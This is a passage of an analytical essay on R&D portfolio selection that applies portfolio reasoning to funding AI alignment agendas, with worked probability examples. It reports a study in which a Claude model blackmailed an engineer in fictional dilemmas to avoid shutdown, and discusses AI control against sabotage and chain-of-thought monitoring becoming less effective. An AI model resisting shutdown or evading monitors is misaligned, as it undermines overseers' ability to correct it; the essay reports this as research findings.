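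The company publicly claimed that the review had added $2.6 billion in value, according to the consultancy EVERSANA, one of whose executives says he helped publish the case. Menke (2013), in *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective*, puts the cost of the work at several million dollars. But Menke, who is also a portfolio consultant, points out that the gain was in expected value, not in money the company had earned. He considers it almost impossible to say how much of the value a company realizes comes from better project selection, because that value also depends on manufacturing and marketing.

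An estimated gain of this kind is also likely to be too high, even if every estimate is honest, because of the same error maximization that affects stock portfolios. If all four plans for each project were really worth 100 after costs, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 20, picking the plan with the highest estimate for each project would appear to add about 21% to their value. The effect would be weaker if all four plans used the same sales forecast, because an error in the forecast would affect them all.

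The process could still have been well worth its cost. Even 1% of the claimed gain would have been $26 million. The panel also benefited regardless of the total gain, because it could debate which projects to fund without reopening the argument about what each was worth.

### General Motors

*Balancing and optimizing a portfolio of R&D projects* (Beaujon, Marin and McDonald, 2001) tests how much exact optimization matters, using a problem based on General Motors' own selection process. It uses an integer program to select projects within limits on money, staff and other resources. It also tries a simpler version that allows the company to fund fractions of projects. This version runs in a spreadsheet and gave reasonable results.

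The shortcut can work because, if money and staff are the only limits, there is always a best solution in which at most two projects receive partial funding. Managers choosing among a hundred small projects then have to decide on at most two by judgment. But rounding can ruin the plan when there are only three large projects, as in the earlier example of the clinical trials.

Beaujon and colleagues also varied the estimated values of the projects, and the selection changed little even when the estimates changed by rather large amounts. For example, if the last project funded is worth 2 per unit of cost, a project estimated to be worth 5 per unit stays in the portfolio even if its true value is half as much. The researchers caution that the selection might be less stable for other sets of projects. Stability would be less likely if many projects had nearly the same value per unit of cost,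 although choosing the wrong one would then sacrifice little value.

The simpler version also has a weakness, because nobody knows how much a partly funded project is worth. Beaujon and colleagues tried several plausible assumptions and concluded that the question needed more research. SmithKline Beecham's four plans are a practical answer, because each team has to estimate its project's value at several levels of funding.

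### Why managers rarely estimate covariances

Neither company's published process relied on a covariance matrix. Menke surveyed 44 organizations about 50 recommended practices for managing project portfolios. The practices did not include estimating correlations between projects. The closest practice was managing the risk from variables that affect many projects, such as the price of oil.

A company with eight large projects has only 28 pairs to judge, which a few specialists could discuss in a day. But with so few projects, it is less clear how the company would use those judgments. In a 2010 article that R&D Today summarizes, Rick Mitchell, Francis Hunt and David Probert argue that probability, average and variance are of no great value for a very small number of projects, and that managers need to rethink what risk and return mean in such cases.

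Suppose a company has four independent projects, each with a 20% chance of earning 100. The expected total and the standard deviation are both 80, but the company cannot earn exactly 80. It has a 41% chance of earning nothing, a 41% chance of earning 100, and an 18% chance of earning more. A manager who needs at least one success to keep the laboratory open will learn more from these probabilities than from the variance.

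This is a good argument against summarizing a small portfolio by its mean and variance, but a weaker one against using probabilities. Even a company that will choose only once has reason to prefer a 20% chance of success to a 10% chance. Correlation also matters. If all four projects depend on a theory that has a 50% chance of being right, and each has a 40% chance of success if it is, the chance of earning nothing is 56%, compared with 41% if the projects were independent with the same overall odds.

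Incentives make the estimates harder to obtain. A team can estimate its own project's chance of success, though Killen and colleagues warn that optimism may skew the estimate. The team usually knows less about other projects and has no reason to look for links with them. A project leader who admits that two projects would probably fail together gives the panel a reason to drop one. The estimates would have to come from people who have no project of their own to defend, such as the independent group at SmithKline Beecham.

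Companies can also stop a project midway, which changes how correlation affects risk. Van Bekkum, Pennings and Smit (2009), in *A real options perspective on R&D portfolio diversification*, simulated two projects that a company could finish by paying 25 each. The value of each finished project followed a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. The company would finish a project only if its value exceeded 25, which happened about 16% of the time.

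With these figures, a correlation of 0.5 between the projects' values becomes only about 0.3 between their payoffs, and a correlation of −1 becomes about −0.1. Two perfectly opposed projects therefore have a combined variance only 10% lower than two independent ones, whereas the standard formula implies that they have no combined risk. The company has already limited its loss on a bad project by stopping it, so a good result on the other project has little loss left to offset. An analyst who asks experts how the projects' values are related and enters the answers directly into a mean-variance model will therefore get the risk wrong.

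Companies also have goals besides making money. Cooper and Edgett describe a typical scoring model with 19 criteria, six of which concern strategy, such as whether a project opens up new technical fields. Companies may choose related projects because staff can apply what they learn in one to the next. A manager can rate such benefits from 1 to 10, but a covariance between two of these ratings would have no clear meaning.

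### What a rough model can reveal

Even a crude calculation can expose conflicting assumptions. Suppose a car company is considering a battery worth 100 if oil becomes expensive and 20 if it stays cheap, and a petrol engine worth 20 if oil becomes expensive and 100 if it stays cheap. Each team assumes the oil price that favors its own project and reports a value of 100. The panel adds these up to 200, but the two projects are worth 120 together at either oil price. Making both teams use the same oil prices corrects the total. It also shows that the projects offset each other's risk, so dropping either one would leave the company exposed to the oil price.

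A panel can also add up the teams' success probabilities. If ten teams each claim a 60% chance, the company should expect six successes. If only three in ten similar projects have usually succeeded, the claims are probably too high on average, even if nobody can tell which teams are exaggerating. Drug companies can compare such claims with published success rates.

As another simple check, Cooper and Edgett recommend adding up the days of staff work that all current projects need and comparing the total with the days available. They say that companies often discover they have two or three times too many projects. In the Australian survey, having the right number of projects for the available resources received the lowest average rating of the six measures.

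*Industrial R&D Project Portfolio Selection Method Using A Multi-Objective Optimization Program* (Kjærgaard-Nielsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a renewable energy company in northern Europe that chose projects by "best practices" and personal judgment, and did not measure its portfolio's performance or risk. The researchers deliberately picked a company with no knowledge of portfolio management, so the case does not show how common this approach is.

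When academics introduced BMW to a mathematical model for selecting R&D projects, the company adopted only the parts that offered the most benefit for the effort. According to *Selecting R&D Projects at BMW* (2001), people on both sides had limited time, and much of the knowledge needed to use the model was not written down.

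## AI alignment funding: the case for diversifying and the main objection

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of its funders want to prevent a catastrophe in which powerful AI systems with other goals escape human control. Like funders of vaccine and energy research, they have many approaches to choose from and no agreement about which will work. But they have almost no past successes to learn from. Some researchers have turned to the idea of a portfolio for guidance, while others think the comparison with finance is a mistake.

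### The main agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, sorts the field into dozens of research agendas. The table combines many of them into eight groups. For each group, it gives an assumption the group relies on and the number of 2025 works the survey lists.

| Agenda | What researchers try to do | What has to be true | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's training according to feedback on its outputs | People can tell good outputs from bad ones | 18 |
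| Interpretability | Work out what a neural network is computing internally | People can understand the internal workings | 202 |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | Models behave in tests as they do in use | 183 |
| AI control | Get useful work from models that may be hostile, while preventing sabotage | The models cannot defeat the safeguards | 22 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior | The written reasoning reflects what the model is doing | 17 |
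| Debate | Have AI systems argue with each other so that people can judge their claims | True claims are easier to argue for than false ones | 6 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that a system's outputs meet a formal definition of safety | The definition captures what people mean by "safe" | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the mathematics of goals and agency | The theory applies to the systems that companies build | 10 |

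The number of works is a poor measure of effort. Iterative alignment has only 18, but the survey estimates that more than 500 people work on it, mostly in AI companies' training teams. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, estimated over 1,000, and half of them are unlikely to have left within a year. The 2024 edition also estimated that interpretability and evaluations each had at least 100 researchers. These are quick guesses, since the reviewers spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. A reader of the 2025 edition also found that one entry listed works with invented titles.

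### Where the money goes

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which covers activities that bring people into the field, such as training programmes. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

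Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose giving in 2026 should come to about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The total is rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and because several figures are guesses. For example, the total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of the relevant grants by November.

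Nobody has a reliable breakdown of alignment funding by research agenda. According to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS, Coefficient Giving's technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, but this figure covers all the technical agendas together. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the $34 million in grants from another large donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, only by broad cause, with about 86% going to AI.

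The largest recent grants only partly show how funding is divided among research agendas, because an organization can work on several agendas and change its mix after it receives the money. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped develop AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and builds benchmarks. Funders also support mixed sets of projects. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on monitors for scheming AI agents, oversight of networks of agents, and tests of biological and cyber risks.

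In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* estimated that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had granted for technical safety that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. The analyst classified most grants by their names alone, and the figures are now out of date.

Larger databases still don't reliably show how much funding each research direction receives. Manifund's Trace database covers $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the topic labels and may have made mistakes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) matched $764 million in itemized grants to research directions and found only about $1 million for interpretability. It also counted 657 interpretability papers in 2025, up from about 34 in 2020, so the true spending must be far higher. The grant figure is low partly because AI companies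 pay many interpretability researchers themselves, and because grants for an organization's general support don't name a research direction.

### The case for a portfolio

The case for a portfolio rests on uncertainty about what future AI systems will be like. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that research teams should work under different assumptions, so that "at least some of us will be right". The main assumption she discussed was how similar future systems would be to current ones. If they are similar, experiments on current systems will teach researchers a lot, but if not, theory may be more useful. Teams can also disagree about whether to specify human values directly or have AI systems learn them from data, and about whether it is safer to build one unified system or many separate parts.

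On this view, a research approach is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that nobody else is exploring. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a unique combination of assumptions. She also suggested that funders could filter proposals for quality and then choose among them by lottery.

Krakovna did not calculate a portfolio, and covering every assumption does not determine how much to spend on each. Suppose there is a 70% chance that future systems will resemble current ones, and a funder needs only one team to succeed. An experimental team has a 30% chance of success if the systems are similar and no chance if they are not. For a theory team, these chances are reversed. The first experimental team adds 21 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, the second adds 15, the third 10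 and the fourth 7. The first theory team adds 9. The funder should therefore fund three experimental teams first, then one theory team before a fourth experimental one.

Later calls for diversification go further. One argument, based directly on finance, is that if the whole field backs the approach with the highest expected value and that approach fails, the field fails too. Individual researchers should still specialize, on this view, but the field should support several lines of work without first settling which is best. A more recent proposal, made in response to the rapid growth in funding, is to spread uncorrelated bets among people with different worldviews and methods, including work on democratic institutions that technical researchers might overlook.

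Neither version includes estimated success probabilities, estimated correlations or a calculated portfolio. The call for uncorrelated bets also assumes that people who think differently will succeed or fail independently, but two groups with opposite worldviews could both fail because powerful AI arrives before either has finished. A project also needs a reasonable chance of success, since one that almost certainly won't work adds little even if it is independent of everything else.

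Coefficient Giving already diversifies its work to account for one uncertainty, which is how soon AI might transform society. One of its teams plans for the possibility that this will happen within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines.

### The objection to the finance analogy

The main objection to diversifying is that investors and alignment funders have different goals. Investors diversify to reduce variance and will accept a lower expected return in exchange. An alignment funder wants to make an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, as unlikely as possible. It should therefore choose whatever gives the largest expected reduction in risk, and it has no reason to accept a smaller reduction in exchange for lower variance.

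According to this objection, the funder should ask two other questions: what each researcher is best at, and whether each person added to an agenda contributes more or less than the last. Someone who is excellent at interpretability may be mediocre at everything else. Returns probably increase at first, since it is hard to do research entirely alone, and diminish later. Alignment is small compared with the rest of machine learning, so it is unclear whether its agendas have reached the point of diminishing returns. Alignment work may also reduce risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, the funder could be right to spend everything on making one type of AI safe, the one most likely to become as capable as people.

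People who make this objection can still accept that a varied portfolio is probably useful for learning which approaches work, but they deny that the finance analogy shows this.

The objection is right about variance. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe has a value of 1, not avoiding it has a value of 0, and no other outcome matters. If q is the chance of avoiding it, the expected value is q and the variance is q(1 − q). Even a very cautious funder should want the highest possible q, because there is no safer middle outcome to choose instead. A variance penalty can't improve the funder's decision, but it can make it worse. For example, raising q from 20% to 40% also raises the variance from 0.16 to 0.24, so a funder using the mean-variance formula with λ above 5 would reject the improvement.

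But the objection does not defeat the other reason to diversify, which is that one success can make another less valuable, as in Nelson's parallel weapons projects. When this happens, the correlation between projects changes the expected reduction in risk itself.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a success by any research team would reduce it to zero. A funder has paid for one interpretability team and can afford one more team. There is a 50% chance that people can understand neural networks well enough for interpretability to work, and if so, each interpretability team has a 60% chance of success. Each therefore has a 30% chance overall. A control team has a 25% chance, but its success doesn't depend on whether people can understand neural networks.

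With two interpretability teams, the chance of at least one success is 42%, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 5.8%. With one interpretability team and one control team, the chance is 47.5%, and the risk falls to about 5.3%. The control team is the better addition even though it is less likely to succeed than a second interpretability team, and it would remain better as long as its chance of success was above 17%. A funder who estimated each team's expected benefit separately would choose the second interpretability team, which would leave a higher risk of catastrophe.

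The objection therefore does not apply to Krakovna's argument, because the chance that at least one team is right is an expected benefit and has nothing to do with reducing variance. It is more damaging to arguments that rely only on what investors do.

If the control team were made up of interpretability researchers who had changed fields, lower productivity might reduce its chance of success below 17%, in which case they should stay where they are. Recruiting new people may be an easier way to diversify than moving experienced ones. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so funders can't assume that money for a neglected agenda will quickly produce good research.

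Increasing returns favor concentration only up to a point. Suppose each agenda needs $50 million to produce anything useful, and has a 40% chance of success once it has that much. A funder with $50 million should put it all into one agenda, since splitting it would achieve nothing. With $100 million, funding two independent agendas would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Concentrating would be better only if the second $50 million raised the first agenda's chance above 64%. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution suggests the field can now afford several large programs, though nobody knows how much any agenda needs.

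Concentrating on the most likely route to powerful AI also requires knowing which route that is. Many early safety researchers worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, before large language models became the leading approach. Their work was still useful. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces how research on learning rewards from human preferences led to a method that became standard for training language models. Few people could have predicted the rise of language models or this use of the earlier research.

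### When one success is enough and when it is not

Research agendas are substitutes if success in one makes success in another less valuable. AI control and alignment training are partly substitutes. If developers could reliably train a model to share their goals, they would have less need to guard against sabotage. Good safeguards would give them more time to improve the training.

Two methods for catching the same misbehavior are also substitutes. Suppose chain-of-thought monitoring and an interpretability tool would each catch 80 of every 100 attempts at sabotage. Adding the tool to the monitoring catches 16 more if their mistakes are independent, but no more if both miss the same attempts. The tool is more valuable if it still works when a model's written reasoning is misleading.

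Other agendas are complements, meaning success in one makes success in another more valuable. An evaluation that finds a model dangerous prevents harm only if the model's developers can fix it or are willing not to use it. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* raises this worry about the large share of money that went to evaluations in 2024.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* helps to distinguish substitutes from complements because it names the problems that each agenda might help to solve. It lists the same two problems for sparse coding and causal abstraction, both interpretability methods: human values are hard to specify, and a superintelligent system could fool its supervisors. These methods are probably substitutes. For research on how abilities develop during training, the review lists a different problem, that an AI system may apply its goals wrongly in new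 situations. If a safe system requires solutions to all three problems, this research complements the two interpretability methods. The review lists no problem for evaluations, which it describes as a barometer for risk.

When research agendas are complements, judging each grant alone can make a good plan look poor. Suppose safety requires both a test that detects hidden goals and a training method that removes them. Independently of the other, each has a 50% chance of being ready in time with a grant and 10% without one.

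| Grants made | Chance that both are ready |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Test only | 5% |
| Training method only | 5% |
| Both | 25% |

Either grant alone adds only 4 percentage points, but the two together add 24. If two funders each consider one of these projects and assume that the other project will get nothing, both may refuse, so they should agree to fund the pair.

Spreading money across different assumptions is useful when teams are trying to solve the same problem. The advice reverses for complements, which are projects that need each other, such as a vaccine and the device that delivers it. Because both must succeed, positive correlation helps, so it is better for them to depend on the same assumption, as long as this doesn't lower either one's chance of success.

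A funder may face some projects that can substitute for each other and others that are all needed. Suppose safety requires solutions to two problems, and a funder can pay for four independent teams, each with a 30% chance of solving the problem it works on. If all four work on one problem, the chance of safety is zero. Three teams on one and one on the other give about 20%, and two on each give about 26%. The even split is best even for a funder with no aversion to risk. Some advocates of diversification argue similarly that safety is the product of many factors, so neglecting one ruins the result. But a factor that one funder neglects rarely falls to zero, because somebody else may be paying for it.

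### One funder and the whole field

The chance of catastrophe depends on everyone's research, so a funder should try to improve the whole field's portfolio, including work that companies and governments pay for. Suppose the best split between two agendas is even, and other funders have put $90 million into the first and $10 million into the second. A new funder with $20 million should give all of it to the second. Its own grants would be undiversified, but the field would be better balanced. A mean-variance calculation for the $20 million alone would not show this, because it leaves out the $100 million that others have already spent.

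Independent funders may therefore have little reason to support iterative alignment, even if it is the most important agenda, because AI companies already employ hundreds of people to do it and profit from models that follow instructions. An outside funder can do more by finding work that companies have little reason to do. Coefficient Giving's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they increasingly look for critical gaps that have attracted no good applications, although this takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals.

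Funders often support the same organizations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters of one research group in 2025, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each funder's grants may be varied, but the overlap between them makes the field less diversified. Some funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund.

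Filling gaps requires coordination as well as good data. If two funders each see that an agenda is short of $40 million, they might both provide it, giving the agenda twice what it needs, or each might leave it to the other and provide nothing. Funders can reduce this problem by sharing their plans or by judging applications together, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two donors did in 2026.

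A small funder can also affect the field by funding new groups that larger funders can support later. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, a group studying how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose this example while raising money for more such grants, so the example does not show how often they succeed.

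## An allocation across alignment agendas with guessed inputs

An alignment funder who wants to spread money across assumptions still has to decide how much weaker an independent agenda can be before it is no longer worth funding. A small example with invented numbers gives an exact answer.

### Choosing the second grant

A funder can support two of three alignment agendas, A1, A2 and B. A1 and A2 share an assumption, and each has a 20% chance of success. B does not depend on that assumption, and its success is independent of theirs. The funder wants at least one success and gains nothing from a second, so a variance penalty would serve no purpose.

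At least one grant has to go to an A agenda, say A1. The other grant makes a difference only if A1 fails, so it should go to whichever agenda is more likely to succeed in that case. A1's failure does not change B's chance. A2's chance after A1 has failed is

(p₂ − p₁₂) / (1 − p₁),

where p₁₂ is again the chance that both succeed. If their correlation is 0.25, both succeed 8% of the time, and A2's chance after a failure is (0.20 − 0.08)/0.80, or 15%. B is therefore the better second grant if its chance of success exceeds 15%, even though A2's is 20%. When A1 and A2 have the same chance p, the threshold simplifies to p(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation.

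An expert may find it easier to judge how likely the shared assumption is to be true than to estimate the correlation. Suppose both A agendas will fail if the assumption is wrong, much as a problem with a vaccine platform blocks every vaccine built on it. Each row of the table keeps their overall chance of success at 20%.

| Chance the assumption is right | Each A agenda's chance if it is right | Correlation | A1 or A2 succeeds | B must exceed |
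|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 0.06 | 35% | 18.75% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 32% | 15% |
| 25% | 80% | 0.75 | 24% | 5% |

If every success is worth the same amount, the funder should compare the expected number of successes, which is 0.4 for the two A agendas and 0.2 plus B's chance of success for the mixed pair. The mixed pair is then better only if B's chance exceeds 20%, whatever the correlation. If a second success is worth half as much as the first, the threshold at a correlation of 0.25 is 17.8%.

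### When the 20% is also a guess

The next table gives the chance that B must exceed if the A agendas are weaker or stronger than expected.

| Chance of success for A1 and A2 | Correlation 0.06 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 18.75% | 15% | 5% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 22.5% | 7.5% |

Funding B is right in all nine cases if B's chance is above 28.1%, and wrong in all nine if it is below 2.5%. Most plausible guesses fall in between. At 17%, for example, funding B is right in six cases, including the middle one, and wrong in three. An error in the 20% can matter as much as an error in the correlation.

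A funder could not use past results to settle such a close choice. To have a 90% chance of telling a 20% success rate from a 15% one, the funder would need about 190 completed agendas of each kind, by the calculation used earlier for success rates in two fields. Alignment research has only dozens of agendas, and most are unfinished.

Uncertainty about the 20% slightly favors B. Suppose it is equally likely that both A agendas have a 10% chance of success or that both have a 30% chance, and that their outcomes are independent at either level. The chance that both succeed is then the average of 1% and 9%, or 5%, which gives a correlation of 0.06. If their outcomes instead have a correlation of 0.25 at either level, B's threshold falls from 15% to about 14%.

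### Evidence about the shared assumptions

A funder can look for evidence about an assumption long before any agenda that relies on it has finished. Suppose each A agenda has a 40% chance of success if the assumption is right. If new evidence raises the probability that the assumption is right from 50% to 70%, B's threshold rises from 15% to 23%, because the A agendas become more likely to succeed and less correlated. If the evidence instead lowers that probability to 30%, the threshold falls to 8%.

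Much alignment training relies on good behavior carrying over from the situations where it was learned to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. One Claude model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also included ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

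The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with 1/28 as much data. The model also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehavior in separate audits.

This is good evidence that some alignment training generalizes. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because most of the experiments used Anthropic's smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models with identical alignment training adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. That supports the idea that earlier training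 affects generalization, but three of the paper's five authors also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two results are not independent.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the best of the many methods they had tried. An expert asked whether "alignment training generalizes" would therefore need to know which training and how different the new situations are. Two agendas that both rely on generalization may also need different kinds of it, which would make them less correlated than they first appear.

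Interpretability agendas assume that people can understand a network's internal parts. Researchers long doubted that people could understand neurons, the network's basic computing units, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

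Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, as does everyone else who wrote the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). But other groups have reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's computations takes about as many neurons as features extracted by a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

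Being able to read each neuron may not be enough to understand a large model, because a person could still be unable to follow what so many neurons do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to process each token, a short piece of text, without their predictions getting much worse. In one family of models, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to 286,000 in the largest. The reply did not test the 90% figure.

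Neurons also have to be useful for safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in altered models. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Interpretability can succeed scientifically and still add little safety if simpler tools do the same job.

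Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Yet the newer findings about neurons make the original goal look more achievable, so an estimate made in late 2025 of interpretability's chances could already be badly out of date.

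Lindsey also gives a reason to pair interpretability with chain-of-thought monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, monitoring written reasoning will catch less, but tools that inspect a model's internal activity could still work. An agenda that stays useful when another's assumption fails is a good candidate for B.

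### What surveys and forecasters can add

A survey that ranks agendas would not supply the inputs for this calculation. Suppose every expert gives A1 and A2 a 20% chance and B a 17% chance. They would all rank B last, but funding A1 and B would give a 33.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 32.0% for A1 and A2. It would be more useful to ask the experts which agenda they would expect to succeed if A1 had failed.

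The spread of answers matters too, so a funder should want the individual answers as well as the ranking. If half of the experts give B a 5% chance and the other half 29%, the average is still 17%, and the funder's best guess is the same as if they all agreed. But finding out which half was right before making the second grant would raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points, more than twice the gain from choosing B over A2 on the average estimate.

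Surveying more experts does not correct an error that most of them share. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Todd had given the survey's milestone only a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027.

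Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so the errors were mainly about what AI could do.

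Such errors would affect every alignment agenda at once. If powerful AI arrives early, A1, A2 and B could all run out of time, so B is not fully independent of the other two. If there is a 25% chance that no agenda finishes in time, while each agenda's overall chance of success and the 0.25 correlation between A1 and A2 stay the same, B's threshold rises from 15% to 16.4%.

AI systems have become much better forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents also caught up with skilled human forecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench.

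These systems could remove one practical obstacle to estimating correlations, the hours an expert needs to judge every pair of projects. A bot could judge the pairs quickly and update its estimates every month. Using more bots would not necessarily help, however. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. A funder would need to select good forecasters, which requires enough questions with known answers.

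Forecasters who were accurate on these questions may be less accurate about research success, on which they may have no track record. The summer questions ran from May to August and had clear answers soon afterwards, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. An alignment agenda may take ten years, and researchers may still disagree about whether it worked. The Metaculus questions also covered many separate events, while a few common factors could determine whether most alignment agendas succeed.

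### Why there is no return history

NIH can at least count deaths, but alignment funders who want to prevent a catastrophe have no comparable measure, because the catastrophe has not happened and nobody can observe how much a research agenda has reduced its probability. There is no agreed substitute. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", although benchmarks can measure some common failures, such as deception and flattery.

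Relying on a benchmark can also lead a funder to reward the wrong work. Suppose a funder had defined the return on Anthropic's training research as the fall in misbehavior on its fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas would have shown a return of up to 21 percentage points, although it did not reduce misbehavior in the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing them.

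Even with a perfect test, it would be unclear how to divide credit between methods. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases and either of two methods would halve the rate. Whichever method a company adopts first will reduce misbehavior by 10 percentage points and the other by only 5, even though they are equally good. Past returns would then partly reflect the order of adoption. Success is also hard to judge when a team changes its goal. If an interpretability team gives up on reverse-engineering a whole network but builds a useful monitor, whether it succeeded depends on how success is defined.

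Automation may soon provide more data on the problems that benchmarks cover. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten alignment failures. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. A funder could estimate success rates from many such experiments.

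But Chen and colleagues distinguish these failures from problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing systems whose work people cannot judge. A success rate from the first group is weak evidence about success in the second. A funder who relied on it could even end up favoring agendas whose progress is easy to measure, which AI agents may soon be able to pursue with little extra funding.

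### Three ways to decide

Suppose the funder's best guesses for the chance of success are 20% for each A agenda and 17% for B, with a correlation of 0.25. The plausible ranges are 10% to 30% for the A agendas, 8% to 25% for B, and 0.06 to 0.75 for the correlation. The table shows the chance of at least one success under the best guess and under the two extremes. Under the equal split, each of the three agendas gets two thirds of a full grant and, by assumption, two thirds of the chance of success it would have with a full grant.

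| Allocation | Best guess | A agendas at 30%, B at 8%, correlation 0.06 | A agendas at 10%, B at 25%, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 32.0% | 49.7% | 12.3% |
| A1 and B | 33.6% | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Equal split | 31.8% | 38.9% | 24.9% |

Under the best guess, A1 and B is the best choice, but it beats the two A agendas by only 1.6 percentage points. This pair does far better than the two A agendas when the A agendas are weak, but 14 points worse when they are strong.

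The equal split does slightly worse than the other allocations under the best guess, but it never falls more than 11 points behind the best allocation in the table. This protection depends on how useful a partial grant is. If two thirds of a grant gives only half of a full grant's chance of success, the equal split's result under the best guess drops to 25%. If it gives 80% of that chance, the result rises to about 37%, which is better than either pair. The equal split's result therefore depends more on the guess about partial grants than on the guess about correlation.

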